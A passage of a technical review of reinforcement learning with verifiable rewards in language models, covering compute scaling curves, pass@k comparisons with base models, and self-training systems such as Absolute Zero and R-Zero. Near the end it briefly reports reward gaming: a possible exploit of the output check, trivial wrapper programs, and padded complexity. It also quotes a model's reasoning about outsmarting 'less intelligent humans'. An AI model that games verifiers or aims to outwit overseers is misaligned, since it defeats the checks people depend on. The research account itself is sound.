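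Those experiments were part of *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), a study of how performance changes with more computation. The researchers note that R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one graphics chip) on Nvidia H800s, or 3.75% of its pretraining compute. Developers had little idea what a larger run would achieve. The researchers used more than 400,000 GPU-hours to find a curve that could predict it.

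They trained mainly an 8-billion-parameter model on about 52,000 mathematics problems and tested it on 1,000 more from the same collection. The score R is the average share of correct answers, and C is the compute used so far. The curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, and A is the ceiling the score approaches as compute grows. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, since C_mid/C is then 1 and the denominator is 2. B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

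In their largest run, which also took 100,000 GPU-hours, A was 0.645 and B was 1.70. With this B, the curve gives:

| Compute, relative to C_mid | Share of the eventual gain |
|---|---|
| Half | 24% |
| Equal | 50% |
| Twice | 76% |
| 4 times | 91% |
| 8 times | 97% |

The stall is therefore gradual. Going from four to eight times C_mid takes as much compute as all the training before it and adds only 6% of the total gain.

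Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first half of the run, and it closely predicted the second half. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, did much worse when fitted to the same data. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the score was levelling off near 65%. The extrapolation was short, since it only doubled the compute. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, though scores on the AIME followed a similar trend.

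### What moves the ceiling

The ceiling A depends on the whole training set-up, not only on the verifier or the tasks. One of the largest changes came from using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates responses and the software that updates the model compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and the added precision reduced this mismatch. A developer whose run levelled off early because of the less precise arithmetic could easily have blamed the problems or the answer key.

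Changing the loss function also raised the ceiling by a large margin. Larger batches and a higher response limit, 32,000 tokens instead of about 14,000, raised it too, though both slowed early progress. The gain from longer responses fits R1-Zero's jump when DeepSeek doubled its limit. A much larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

Once Khatri and colleagues had combined the best choices, undoing any one of them in most cases barely changed the ceiling, though it did change how much compute the run needed. Three identical runs gave ceilings within about 0.02 of one another, so smaller differences mean little.

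With small batches, scores on other benchmarks stopped improving early, while the score on held-out problems from the training collection kept rising. A loop can therefore stall on the abilities a developer cares about before the held-out score levels off.

### Tests of the curve in 2026

Later work supports the curve but shows how hard it is to tell from a simpler one. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compare it with a log-linear law:

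R(C) = R₀ + b · log(C / C_ref)

Here b and the reference compute C_ref are constants. Every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. The law can't hold forever, because a score can't pass 100%, but it may describe the middle of a run well. Cheng and colleagues mention several 2026 studies that use it, including Meta's report on its model Muse Spark, where training scores rose with the logarithm of the number of steps.

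They trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps, fitted both curves, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute. Over the first 200 steps, the curves were often almost indistinguishable. After that, a run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the log-linear law, while a run on mathematics and programming levelled off, as the saturating curve predicts. The log-linear law increasingly overestimated the second run's scores. A developer who sees only the early part of a run therefore can't tell whether a ceiling is near.

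The forecasts were reliable for mathematics but much less reliable for programming and planning, where scores fluctuated more during training. Khatri and colleagues had forecast programming scores well, but they had also trained on programming and tested on problems from the same source. Cheng and colleagues used separate benchmarks, which is a harder test and closer to what a developer wants to know.

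Cheng and colleagues also offer an explanation for both curves. In their mathematical model, training mainly shifts probability towards strategies that work, and both formulas approximate this shift over a limited range of compute. The derivation assumes a single training problem and a model that has already learned to carry out each strategy, so it explains why the curves fit but doesn't predict where the ceiling will be.

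## What this training adds to the base model

A higher first-try score after training may mean that the model has learned to solve new problems, or that it solves the same ones more reliably. To tell which, researchers compare models on pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k tries succeeds. They set k in the hundreds to include problems a model rarely solves. If training adds abilities, the trained model should stay ahead of the base model however many tries each gets.

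### Base models catch up

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reinforcement learning usually doesn't add reasoning capacity. They compared Qwen and Llama models of up to 32 billion parameters with RLVR-trained versions of the same models. The trained versions did better with one try, but with tens or hundreds of tries the base models caught up and then passed them in mathematics, programming and problems with images. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter base model scored about 9 points higher than its trained version at 128 tries.

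A made-up example with two problems shows how the curves can cross. Suppose the base model solves the first problem 20% of the time and the second 1% of the time, while the trained model solves the first 90% of the time and the second never. Training has raised the average first-try score from 10.5% to 45%. With 256 tries, the base model is almost certain to solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so it averages 96%. The trained model can't get past 50%. GRPO could easily make a model lose the ability to solve the second problem, because a group of eight samples contains a correct solution to it less than 8% of the time, while updates from other problems keep changing the model's behavior.

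Yue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 2,000 competition problems and tested it along the way.

| GRPO steps | Pass@1, training problems | Pass@1, held-out problems | Pass@256, held-out problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The first 150 steps produced most of the useful gain and lowered pass@256 by less than a point. The next 300 steps raised the training score by 16.4 points but the held-out score by only 3.2, and pass@256 fell by 4.4. Much of the drop in pass@256 therefore came while the model was overfitting a small pool of problems. Five other algorithms had similar results to GRPO, with pass@256 between 67.0% and 69.7% on the held-out problems. After a short run, the model could solve about as many problems in 256 attempts as it could before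 training.

Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, found a similar gap between training and test scores. Every ten steps, they kept only the single strongest direction of change in each weight matrix. The model then earned clearly less reward in training but did almost as well on the test. They read this as support for the view that RLVR mainly tunes how a model samples. The result more directly shows that some of the reward gained in training doesn't carry over to new problems.

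### Reachable answers made more likely

Yue and colleagues infer from the crossing curves that current RLVR raises the probability of answers the base model could already reach and adds no new ones. In their tests on the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems when given many tries. The trained version solved 19, all of them among those 23. In a sample of programming tasks, the trained model solved 20, and the base model solved 19 of these.

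Their other check uses perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a model:

perplexity = exp( − average log-probability per token )

The trained model's solutions had no higher perplexity under the base model than the base model's own more typical solutions. This is weaker evidence than the overlap in solved problems, because it covers only two AIME problems and an average over tokens can hide the few that matter. If five tokens in a 1,000-token solution become a thousand times less likely, the perplexity rises by only 3.5%, but the chance of producing the whole solution falls by a factor of 10¹⁵.

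A comparison with distillation, in which a model trains on a stronger model's solutions, strengthens the inference. A Qwen model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored well above its base model at every k. Pass@k can therefore show when training expands the range of problems a model can solve, and it showed no such gain for the RLVR-trained model in the same comparison.

AlphaGo Zero began with random moves and had no such ceiling. RLVR, like AlphaProof's training, can't start from random outputs, and Yue and colleagues suggest that this explains the difference. Pretraining makes the first successes possible but also limits the search, because most outputs that the pretrained model is unlikely to produce are nonsense and get no reward. Their paper was a runner-up for best paper at NeurIPS 2025, and later studies have largely adopted its test.

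### A loop with an exact verifier and no teacher

Strozzi (2026), in *Teacher-Free Self-Training Amplifies but Does Not Compound*, tested this question on expert iteration, with no larger model and no answer key that a lucky guess could satisfy. The tasks ask for short programs that transform text, like the Excel feature that completes a column from a few examples. For example, a program might have to turn "Ada Lovelace" into "A. Lovelace" and "Alan Turing" into "A. Turing". One solution takes the first letter, adds a full stop and a space, and copies the last word. A program that always writes "A." before the last word also fits both examples, but it would wrongly turn "Grace Hopper" into "A. Hopper".

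Such tasks are easy to create because the software starts with the solution. It draws a random program, runs it on made-up names, dates, email addresses and codes, and keeps the inputs and outputs as examples. The model sees two of a task's twelve examples and must write a program that also works on the other ten. The verifier runs the model's program and compares its outputs with the correct ones character by character. A different random program fits the two visible examples only about 0.5% of the time.

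The starting point was a version of Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, that already had some training in the language, on programs with up to three parts. In each round the model attempted fresh tasks. Strozzi kept the programs that also worked on the hidden examples and fine-tuned the next version on those alone. The random program behind a task never entered the training data. Strozzi ran two rounds and repeated the whole process four times with different random seeds. The easy test set has 200 tasks with up to three program parts, and the hard set has 200 with up to four. One of the four runs gave these results:

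| Test set | Tries per task | Before self-training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 8 | 46.0% | 53.0% |
| Easy | 64 | 68.0% | 61.5% |
| Hard | 8 | 38.0% | 46.0% |
| Hard | 64 | 57.5% | 52.5% |

In all four runs and on both sets, the starting model beat the trained model at 64 tries, by 6 to 15 tasks out of 200. The gains at eight tries also slowed. Averaged over the runs, they fell from 7.2 points in the first round to 1.9 in the second on the easy set, and from 5.1 to 2.8 on the hard set. Strozzi had decided to count self-training as compounding, with each gain making the next one easier, if the gains sped up or if the trained model's score at eight tries passed the starting model's at 64, but neither happened.

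Training on varied solutions did not prevent the narrowing. The number of different correct programs per solved task in the training data rose from 2.8 to 4.1 between rounds, but the trained model gained less than half as much from extra tries as the starting model did.

The experiment was small, with one model, one artificial language and two rounds of self-training, and the hard-set score was still rising when it ended. Strozzi also points out that the loop had no means of exploring, since it only fine-tuned on programs the model had already found. It was therefore unlikely to find much that the starting model couldn't. The result is better evidence about short runs of expert iteration than about reinforcement learning over thousands of steps.

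### Longer training with resets

The main counterexample is ProRL, a 2025 study by researchers at Nvidia. By Strozzi's account, its training raised pass@k at both small and large k and solved some problems that the base model failed however many attempts it was given. It also worked on graph-colouring puzzles larger than those in training. (These puzzles require colouring the points of a network so that no two linked points match.) Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) report in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* that ProRL's researchers argue earlier studies stopped after a few hundred steps, too soon for new abilities to develop.

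Long training runs are hard to sustain, and *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report by the ProRL researchers and others at Nvidia, describes how they sustained one. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 tasks in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions, using about 16,000 GPU-hours. The main danger was entropy collapse. Entropy measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. When it collapses, the samples in a group become nearly identical, so GRPO has little to compare.

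To prevent this, they sampled with more randomness, let unlikely tokens gain probability faster than standard clipping allows, and kept a weak penalty for drifting from a reference copy of the model. As the model moved away from the reference copy, the penalty held back further improvement. So whenever scores levelled off or fell, they replaced the reference with the current model and restarted the optimizer, the part of the training program that sets the updates to the model's weights. When they extended the first run without a reset, its programming score dropped sharply, but it recovered after a reset. That stall came mainly from the training method, not the supply of tasks.

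First-try scores rose by 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming and 54.8% on logic puzzles. Part of the puzzle gain came from formatting, because the starting model kept putting its answers between the wrong markers. On some of the harder kinds of puzzle, the model often made no meaningful progress. The researchers think it lacked the skills or background knowledge and may need more fine-tuning data, which is close to what Yue and colleagues would predict. Because these scores count only first tries, they don't show whether the trained model can solve problems that the starting model couldn't solve even with more tries.

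The starting model had also been distilled from DeepSeek-R1's solutions before this training, which had already widened the range of problems it could solve. Distillation doesn't account for ProRL's result, since the comparison is with the distilled model itself. But as Yue and colleagues suggest, reinforcement learning may have more to build on in a distilled model.

### Sixty worked solutions

GRPO learns nothing from a problem when every sample fails, so the problems just beyond a model's reach are the ones it can't use. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the model a little help there. Each of three rounds has three steps:

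1. The model tries each training problem up to 256 times, and the number of tries before its first success sets the problem's difficulty.
2. A teacher writes solutions to 20 problems for the model to train on. Ten are barely within reach, and ten went unsolved in 256 tries.
3. GRPO trains the model on a range of problems that suits its current level.

Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points over the starting models, while ordinary RLVR lowered it by 0.5. The study also reports that the trained models solved 226 of the 538 cases in which a starting model had failed all 256 attempts at a test problem. They failed on 38 problems that the starting models had solved.

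The gain in pass@256 is sounder evidence than the counts of unsolved problems, which don't all match it. For one Qwen model, the study lists 86 unsolved problems, but its benchmark scores imply 53. The starting scores are also surprisingly low. Qwen3-8B solved 23% of the 2024 AIME problems within 256 tries and 12% of the 2025 ones. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, measured 68% for the plain base version of that model on four years of the AIME. Something in the set-up, perhaps a short limit on response length, may have held the starting models back. If the limit was the cause, some of the improvement could come from learning to finish an answer within it.

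Taken at face value, the result fits what Yue and colleagues found about distillation. If the roughly 60 teacher-written solutions account for the gain, a loop may need only occasional outside help to keep improving. But Cai and colleagues compare the whole method with ordinary RLVR, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the solutions and how much from choosing problems by difficulty.

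### Shrinkage before expansion

Yao and colleagues try to reconcile the two sides by arguing that each has observed a different stage of the same process. They study a model choosing among a few options. Let π(v) be the probability of option v, A(v) its advantage, η the learning rate, and z(v) the number inside the model that determines the probability. The expected change in z(v) from one update is

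η · π(v) · [ (1 − π(v)) · A(v) − Σ π(u) · A(u) ]

where the sum runs over all the other options u. Because of the π(v) at the front, an option that the model rarely picks hardly moves, however good it is.

Take three options with rewards of 0.5, 1 and 0, where the best one is rare at first. With a large group of samples, the advantage is the reward minus the average reward, and the formula gives these values for η = 1:

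| | Reward 0.5 | Reward 1 | Reward 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability early in training | 50% | 1% | 49% |
| Change in z | +0.120 | +0.007 | −0.127 |
| Probability later | 97% | 2% | 1% |
| Change in z | −0.005 | +0.010 | −0.005 |

Early on, the mediocre option gains about 16 times as much as the best one, which can therefore lose probability, shrinking the model's reach. Once the mediocre option dominates, the average reward is slightly above 0.5, so the mediocre option's advantage turns negative. The best option then gains at its expense, and the model's reach begins to expand.

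The second stage depends on the two good options having different rewards. In RLVR, a correct answer usually earns 1 however the model found it, and if both options earned 1, the common one would keep its lead. Yao and colleagues justify the difference by a technical weighting in the update. A simpler justification is that an option may be an early step in a solution, and one step might lead to the right answer half the time while another always does. The rare option must also appear in the samples occasionally, so the account explains how training could make a rare solution more common, but not how it could find one the model never produces.

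Their experiments give the theory only partial support. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with ordinary GRPO lost entropy quickly and did not regain it, so there was no sign of a second stage. Entropy did fall and then rise under a variant that penalizes below-average outputs without directly rewarding good ones. With 256 tries per problem on the 2025 AIME, the variant solved 20 of 30 problems (66.7%), while ordinary GRPO and the base model each solved 14 (46.7%). This suggests that part of the narrowing comes from how GRPO rewards success, and that a different update rule can avoid it.

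### The few decisions that change

Zhang and colleagues examined the gain token by token. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, which raised its first-try score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. They then built a hybrid in which the base model writes the solution while both models compute their preferred next token. Where the two differ, the hybrid uses the trained model's token. The hybrid recovered 90.5% of the gain by replacing about 4% of the base model's tokens, or roughly 250 in an average response.

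The first word accounted for about a third of the gain. The trained model nearly always opened with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same raised its score to 13.2%. Later tokens contributed more, and no simple rule could replace them. The trained model used "Wait" almost six times per response, but a rule that inserted "Wait" after certain steps cut the base model's score to 4.5%. In a sample of successful responses, three quarters of the tokens borrowed from the trained model were ordinary changes of wording. Training had taught the model which token to use at a particular point, which is harder to imitate than frequent use of "Wait".

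RLVR does more than make the base model's likely responses likelier. Zhang and colleagues tested a sampler that does only that, by raising the probability of each whole response to the fourth power. On an easier benchmark, it recovered between 18% and 27% of RLVR's gain, depending on the model. On the AIME, it brought no consistent gain and left more responses without a final answer. A base model's most likely answer to a hard problem is often wrong, so making that answer likelier doesn't help. RLVR raises the probability of correct answers, including some that the base model seldom gives. This is compatible with the view of Yue and colleagues, who claim only that the base model could already produce those answers.

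The hybrid also helps separate the gain in accuracy from the loss of variety. Across 16 responses to the same problem, the base model produced an average of 15.6 different openings, the trained model 3.2 and the hybrid 9.7.

| Qwen3-4B, 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

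At 256 tries the trained model was no longer ahead of the base model, but the hybrid was 6.1 points ahead of the trained model. Choosing one of the two models at random for each whole response gave only 61.5%, so the advantage came from combining them within a response. The hybrid's lead over the base model could still be chance, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.3 to 10.7 points. Zhang and colleagues' result shows that it is possible to keep most of the accuracy gain while avoiding most of the loss of variety, but they don't claim that the hybrid reaches solutions the base model could never write.

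Loss of variety may not fully explain the crossover either. When Yue and colleagues raised a trained model's sampling temperature until its entropy matched the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still did better.

### Lucky guesses

With enough tries, a model can get a right answer without solving the problem. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so uniform random guessing would succeed on 23% of problems in 256 tries and on 64% in 1,024. Real models don't guess uniformly, but a model that gives more varied answers has more chances to hit the right one by luck. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, 16 responses contained an average of 9.4 different final answers for the base model and 8.0 for the trained model. Some of the base model's advantage at large k could therefore be luck.

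The problem is worst on multiple-choice tests. In Yao and colleagues' tests on MMLU-Pro, whose questions have up to ten options, the base model scored 28.1% with one try and 100% with 256. Some of those correct answers were plainly lucky guesses. Ordinary GRPO training lowered the 256-try score to 90.6%, which may only mean that the trained model repeated its wrong answers more consistently.

Yue and colleagues anticipated the objection and read solutions to problems that a model solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model produced at least one sound solution to 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model to 23 of 25. On the AIME, after they removed problems that were easy to guess, the base model did so for five of six problems and the trained model for four of six.

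Such judgments are hard, though. One of the base-model solutions they print as correct concerns the 900 residents of a town and their possessions. It adds 195, 367, 562 and 900 and gets 1,924 instead of 2,024, then subtracts 805 instead of 905. The two errors cancel, so it reaches the right answer, 73. The method at that point is sound, so calling the solution correct is defensible, but a strict grader would reject it.

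Lucky guesses can't explain the same crossover in programming, where a guess will almost never pass a full set of tests, or in Strozzi's experiment, where a program has to work on hidden examples. The crossover is therefore real in at least some settings, though its size on mathematics benchmarks is less certain.

### How many tries count

A model that fails a problem 256 times in a row may still be able to solve it. With a success rate of 0.3% per attempt, it would fail that often 46% of the time. At the usual 95% confidence, 256 failures rule out only success rates above about 1.2%. Cai and colleagues report 226 newly solved problems, but some of the starting models might have solved a few of these with another 256 attempts. The average gain in pass@256 doesn't have this weakness, since every model had the same number of attempts.

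Strozzi ran into the same problem. The starting model at first solved no tasks of some types, but there were only three to five tasks of each type, with eight tries per task. When Strozzi tested more tasks of those types, the model solved between 5% and 38% of them. Strozzi therefore wants more testing to confirm the zeros behind claims like ProRL's, which rest on problems with no successes. This is reasonable, but Strozzi's results don't refute ProRL, whose puzzles are of a different kind.

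Allowing unlimited tries would not distinguish one model from another, because, as Yue and colleagues concede, a program choosing tokens at random would eventually write every correct solution. They argue that base models succeed within 128 or 1,024 tries, which is a practical number to run. A claim about what a model can do should therefore state how many tries it is allowed.

The sensible number of attempts per question depends on the use. A programmer with a good test suite can run 256 attempts and keep the one that passes, so it helps that the base model can solve a wider range of problems. Someone who asks a medical question has no way to pick the right answer out of 256. For that person, a model that is right once in a thousand tries has no useful ability to answer the question, and training that makes it right half the time adds that ability.

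Making each step more reliable can also let a model solve problems that were previously out of reach. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It will solve the whole problem about once in ten billion tries, far more than anyone could realistically run. If training raises each step to 90%, the model succeeds 35% of the time. AlphaProof may be an example, since its final version used a small search to prove Olympiad problems that earlier versions could not prove with a far larger one. The benchmarks in these studies are mostly problems the base model can sometimes solve in full, so they would seldom reveal this kind of gain.

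### Conflicts and differences in method

| Study | Starting model | Training | Result at the largest k |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yue and colleagues | Mostly plain base models | RLVR, 450 steps in their own run | Starting model level or ahead |
| Strozzi | Small model trained in the task language | Two rounds of expert iteration | Starting model ahead |
| Zhang and colleagues | Plain base model | GRPO, 460 steps | Level |
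| Yao and colleagues | Base model pretrained for mathematics | GRPO | Trained model level or ahead in mathematics, behind on MMLU-Pro |
| Cai and colleagues | Five models of several kinds | GRPO with teacher-written solutions | Trained model ahead |
| ProRL | Distilled model | Thousands of steps with resets | Trained model ahead |

Most of these results are compatible. The curriculum study used a teacher, and its ordinary RLVR runs left pass@256 roughly unchanged, which is consistent with Yue and colleagues' findings. Strozzi's loop had no way to explore and ended after two rounds. Yao and colleagues' GRPO model beat its base model on the 2024 AIME at 256 tries, contrary to the pattern Yue and colleagues found on that test, but only by two of the 30 problems.

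Papers disagree more sharply about the effects of penalizing a model for drifting from a reference copy. Yue and colleagues found that the penalty left the first-try score about the same and greatly reduced pass@128. *Scaling Up RL*, from Nvidia, found that it preserved variety and kept long runs stable. The Nvidia team used a penalty a tenth as strong, started from a distilled model and kept renewing the reference copy, any of which could explain the difference.

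The remaining disagreement is about training length. In Yue and colleagues' run, pass@256 was still falling at step 450, and faster than before. ProRL and the two-stage account both imply that it would start to rise if training continued in the right way. Comparing the two runs can't settle the question, because ProRL started from a distilled model and trained on a wide mix of tasks, while Yue and colleagues used a plain base model and 2,000 mathematics problems. Settling it would take a run of several thousand steps from a plain base model, on a large and varied pool of problems, with pass@256 measured throughout.

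## Absolute Zero and R-Zero, which write their own tasks

The answer-checked loops described so far trained on problems that people had written, and a long run on a fixed set of problems tends to overfit it. In two systems from 2025, Absolute Zero and R-Zero, the model writes every task it trains on, though both systems start from an ordinary pretrained language model and so still depend on human text. In Absolute Zero, the tasks are puzzles about short programs, and a Python interpreter checks the answers. In R-Zero, they are mathematics questions, and the solving model's own most common answer serves as the answer key. R-Zero therefore has no external verifier, so comparing the two systems gives some idea of how much one helps.

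### Three puzzles from one program

In *Absolute Zero*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) build each task from a program, an input and the output the program returns, then hide one of the three for the model to work out.

| Hidden part | What the solver sees | What counts as correct |
|---|---|---|
| Output | The program and an input | The value Python computes |
| Input | The program and an output | Any input that produces this output |
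| Program | Half of the input-output examples and a short description | A program that also works on the other half |

A program that doubles every number in a list and adds up the results returns 12 for the input 1, 2, 3. A solver asked for the input may answer with the single number 6, because that also gives 12.

The model proposes a program and an input, and the Python interpreter runs them to produce the answer key with almost no work. A proposal enters the pool if it runs without an error, avoids a list of forbidden modules and returns the same value on two runs. Comparing two runs catches most, but not all, programs with a random element.

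The grading is usually exact, but a wrong program can pass if it happens to fit every example. The check on output puzzles also appears to evaluate the solver's answer as Python code. If so, the solver could pass by answering "17 * 23" where the answer is 391, without doing the multiplication.

In Absolute Zero, one model both proposes and solves tasks. Zhao and colleagues supplied only one task, a program that returns its input unchanged, and the model wrote the rest of its starting pool. During training, each prompt for a puzzle about predicting a program's output or input included six earlier tasks and an instruction to write something different.

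### The proposer's reward

The solver attempts each proposed task eight times. If r is the share of attempts that succeed, the proposer earns

reward = 1 − r, or 0 if r is 0 or 1

A task that the solver gets right in one of eight attempts earns 0.875, and one it gets right in seven earns 0.125. A task earns nothing if all eight attempts fail or all eight succeed. For a task with a true success rate of p, the expected reward is (1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸, which is highest at p = 26%. Much harder tasks earn less on average because the solver often fails all eight attempts. A task that it solves 5% of the time has an expected reward of 0.29, less than half the maximum.

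The solver earns 1 point for a correct answer and loses points for wrong or badly formatted ones. Training compares each output's reward with the average for the same role and puzzle type, whereas GRPO compares the rewards of several attempts at one task.

### Better mathematics from programming puzzles

Zhao and colleagues tested the trained models on three programming benchmarks and six mathematics benchmarks, none of which supplied training tasks. The overall score is the mean of the programming average and the mathematics average.

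| Base model | Programming | Mathematics | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.0 → 55.2 | 27.5 → 38.4 | 39.8 → 46.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3B | 51.2 → 54.9 | 18.8 → 26.5 | 35.0 → 40.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7B | 56.6 → 61.6 | 23.9 → 39.1 | 40.2 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14B | 60.0 → 63.6 | 20.2 → 43.0 | 40.1 → 53.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 8B | 28.5 → 31.6 | 3.4 → 6.8 | 16.0 → 19.2 |

Mathematics scores improved most, although all the puzzles were about programs. Models trained on human-written programming tasks gained an average of only 0.65 points in mathematics.

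The 7B coder model's overall score was also 1.8 points above the best rival of its size trained on human-written tasks. It leads partly because the score combines two subjects, and most of the rivals had trained on only one. In mathematics alone, the best rival scored 45.8 and the coder model scored 39.1. Each model also had a single attempt per problem, and some of the tests are small, so a 1.8-point lead is weak evidence that the coder model is better. The gains over the base models are too large to dismiss on those grounds.

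Training the proposer contributed surprisingly little. When Zhao and colleagues trained only the solver and simply prompted the proposer, the 7B base model scored 45.4, against 46.8 for the full system. Removing earlier tasks from the proposer's prompt lowered the score further, to 43.8. Zhao and colleagues suggest that seeing these tasks helps the proposer write more varied ones. The loop that wrote program specifications also did worse when its prompt examples stayed the same.

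### A majority vote as the answer key

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, make two copies of a base model and train them in turns. One, the Challenger, writes mathematics questions. The other, the Solver, answers each question ten times, and its most common answer becomes the label. If p is the share of answers that agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is

1 − 2 · |p − ½|

The reward for a question is 1 when 5 of 10 answers agree, 0.6 when 7 do, and 0 when all 10 do. Questions also lose reward for repetition, so one whose wording closely resembles a fifth of the batch loses 0.2.

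After its turn, the Challenger writes 8,000 questions. The system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers agree, and the Solver trains on them with GRPO, earning a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the label. Some labels therefore reflect only a plurality, as small as three answers in ten.

Absolute Zero's rule and R-Zero's look similar, but r in Absolute Zero is the share of answers that are correct, while p in R-Zero is only the share that agree with one another. A Solver that makes the same mistake in five out of ten answers therefore earns the Challenger the maximum reward.

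### R-Zero's scores by round

Huang and colleagues followed three Qwen3 models over four rounds of 15 training steps each. The scores are averages over mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7B | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4B | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

Nearly all the improvement came in the first round. After that round, the two smaller models were within a hundredth of a point of their best scores, and the 4B model had made 84% of its eventual gain. Further rounds added little and then lowered scores, though every model finished well above its starting score. Huang and colleagues conclude that larger models can train for more rounds before their scores fall. Three model sizes are weak evidence for that, and the 1.7B model's partial recovery in the fourth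 round suggests that changes of about a point may not mean much.

They also ran Absolute Zero on the same base models, along with a version of R-Zero whose Challenger had no training.

| Base model | Start | Untrained Challenger | Absolute Zero | R-Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 42.6 | 45.0 | 46.4 | 49.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.6 | 52.1 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.6 | 27.5 | 27.2 | 29.3 |
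| OctoThinker-8B | 36.4 | 37.0 | 36.6 | 38.5 |

(The 4B model's score after three rounds is 49.9 here and 49.1 in the measurements by round.)

R-Zero did better on mathematics in all four cases, so an exact verifier showed no advantage in this short stretch of training. However, the comparison favors R-Zero because it practised on mathematics questions, while Absolute Zero practised on programs. On general reasoning tests, R-Zero led with three of the models, by 0.1 to 4.6 points, and trailed by 4.9 with the fourth. If correct labels matter, they should matter more in later rounds, when errors have had time to build up.

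### Why voted labels get worse

Training on a majority vote can improve a model because the most common of several answers is usually more accurate than a single answer, as it was for DeepSeek-R1-Zero on the AIME. The training brings the accuracy of single answers closer to that of the vote, which would explain R-Zero's quick first gain. Once single answers agree with the vote, little of this benefit remains.

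The labels should also become less accurate as the questions get harder. Suppose the Solver gives only two different answers to a question, one right and one wrong, and a tie among ten votes goes either way at random. The binomial formula then gives:

| Chance that a single answer is right | Label right, all questions | Label right, questions R-Zero would keep |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 94% |
| 60% | 73% | 69% |
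| 40% | 27% | 31% |

This example is somewhat pessimistic, because real wrong answers are often scattered over many values, and a correct answer can then win with fewer votes. But the problem is hard to avoid, because the Challenger earns the most for questions that divide the Solver, and a divided vote is the least reliable kind. If the wrong answer wins, GRPO reinforces it, and the Solver will probably give it more consistently next time. Nothing in the loop can detect the mistake. In Absolute Zero, by contrast, a solver that misreads a program gets a zero however often it repeats the error.

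Huang and colleagues filter questions partly because very low agreement often means an ambiguous question or a bad label. Without the filter, the 4B model's mathematics score fell from 49.1 to 47.4 and its general reasoning score from 31.2 to 26.7. Removing the penalty for repeated questions instead lowered the mathematics score more, to 45.8. Bad labels are therefore a likely cause of the later decline, but a narrowing range of questions or a loss of variety in the Solver's answers could produce the same curve. Training on the same questions with correct labels would distinguish between these causes.

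### Correct answers to trivial puzzles

Absolute Zero checks answers with a Python interpreter, which prevents false labels but not pointless tasks. In a side experiment, Zhao and colleagues asked the model to build new programs out of earlier ones, hoping the tasks would get harder as programs accumulated. The model often wrote a new program f that just returned the result of the old program g, so that f(g(x)) = g(x). The solver learns nothing new from such a task, even though Python grades it correctly.

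Zhao and colleagues report this only for the variant, which they dropped, though later papers sometimes describe it as the general tendency of Absolute Zero's proposer. In their main run, measures of the programs' complexity and variety rose. Some of that complexity was probably padding, because when the solver reconstructed a program from examples, its version was on average slightly simpler than the proposer's. In the theorem-writing loops, conjectures likewise grew longer instead of deeper.

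In its reasoning for one proposed task, the Llama model called for an "absolutely ludicrous and convoluted Python function" and gave the aim as outsmarting intelligent machines and "less intelligent humans". Zhao and colleagues call this an "uh-oh moment" and argue that such loops still need human oversight. The prompt had asked for a hard intelligence test, which may account for some of the wording.

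The main runs lasted up to 500 steps, and Zhao and colleagues report no decline like R-Zero's. On tests that resemble the training puzzles, however, the smallest model (3B) levelled off, while the 7B and 14B models kept improving beyond 200 steps. When they started from LeetCode programming problems instead of the model's own tasks, programming scores rose faster at first but plateaued at about the same level, and mathematics scores ended lower.

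### Learnable information

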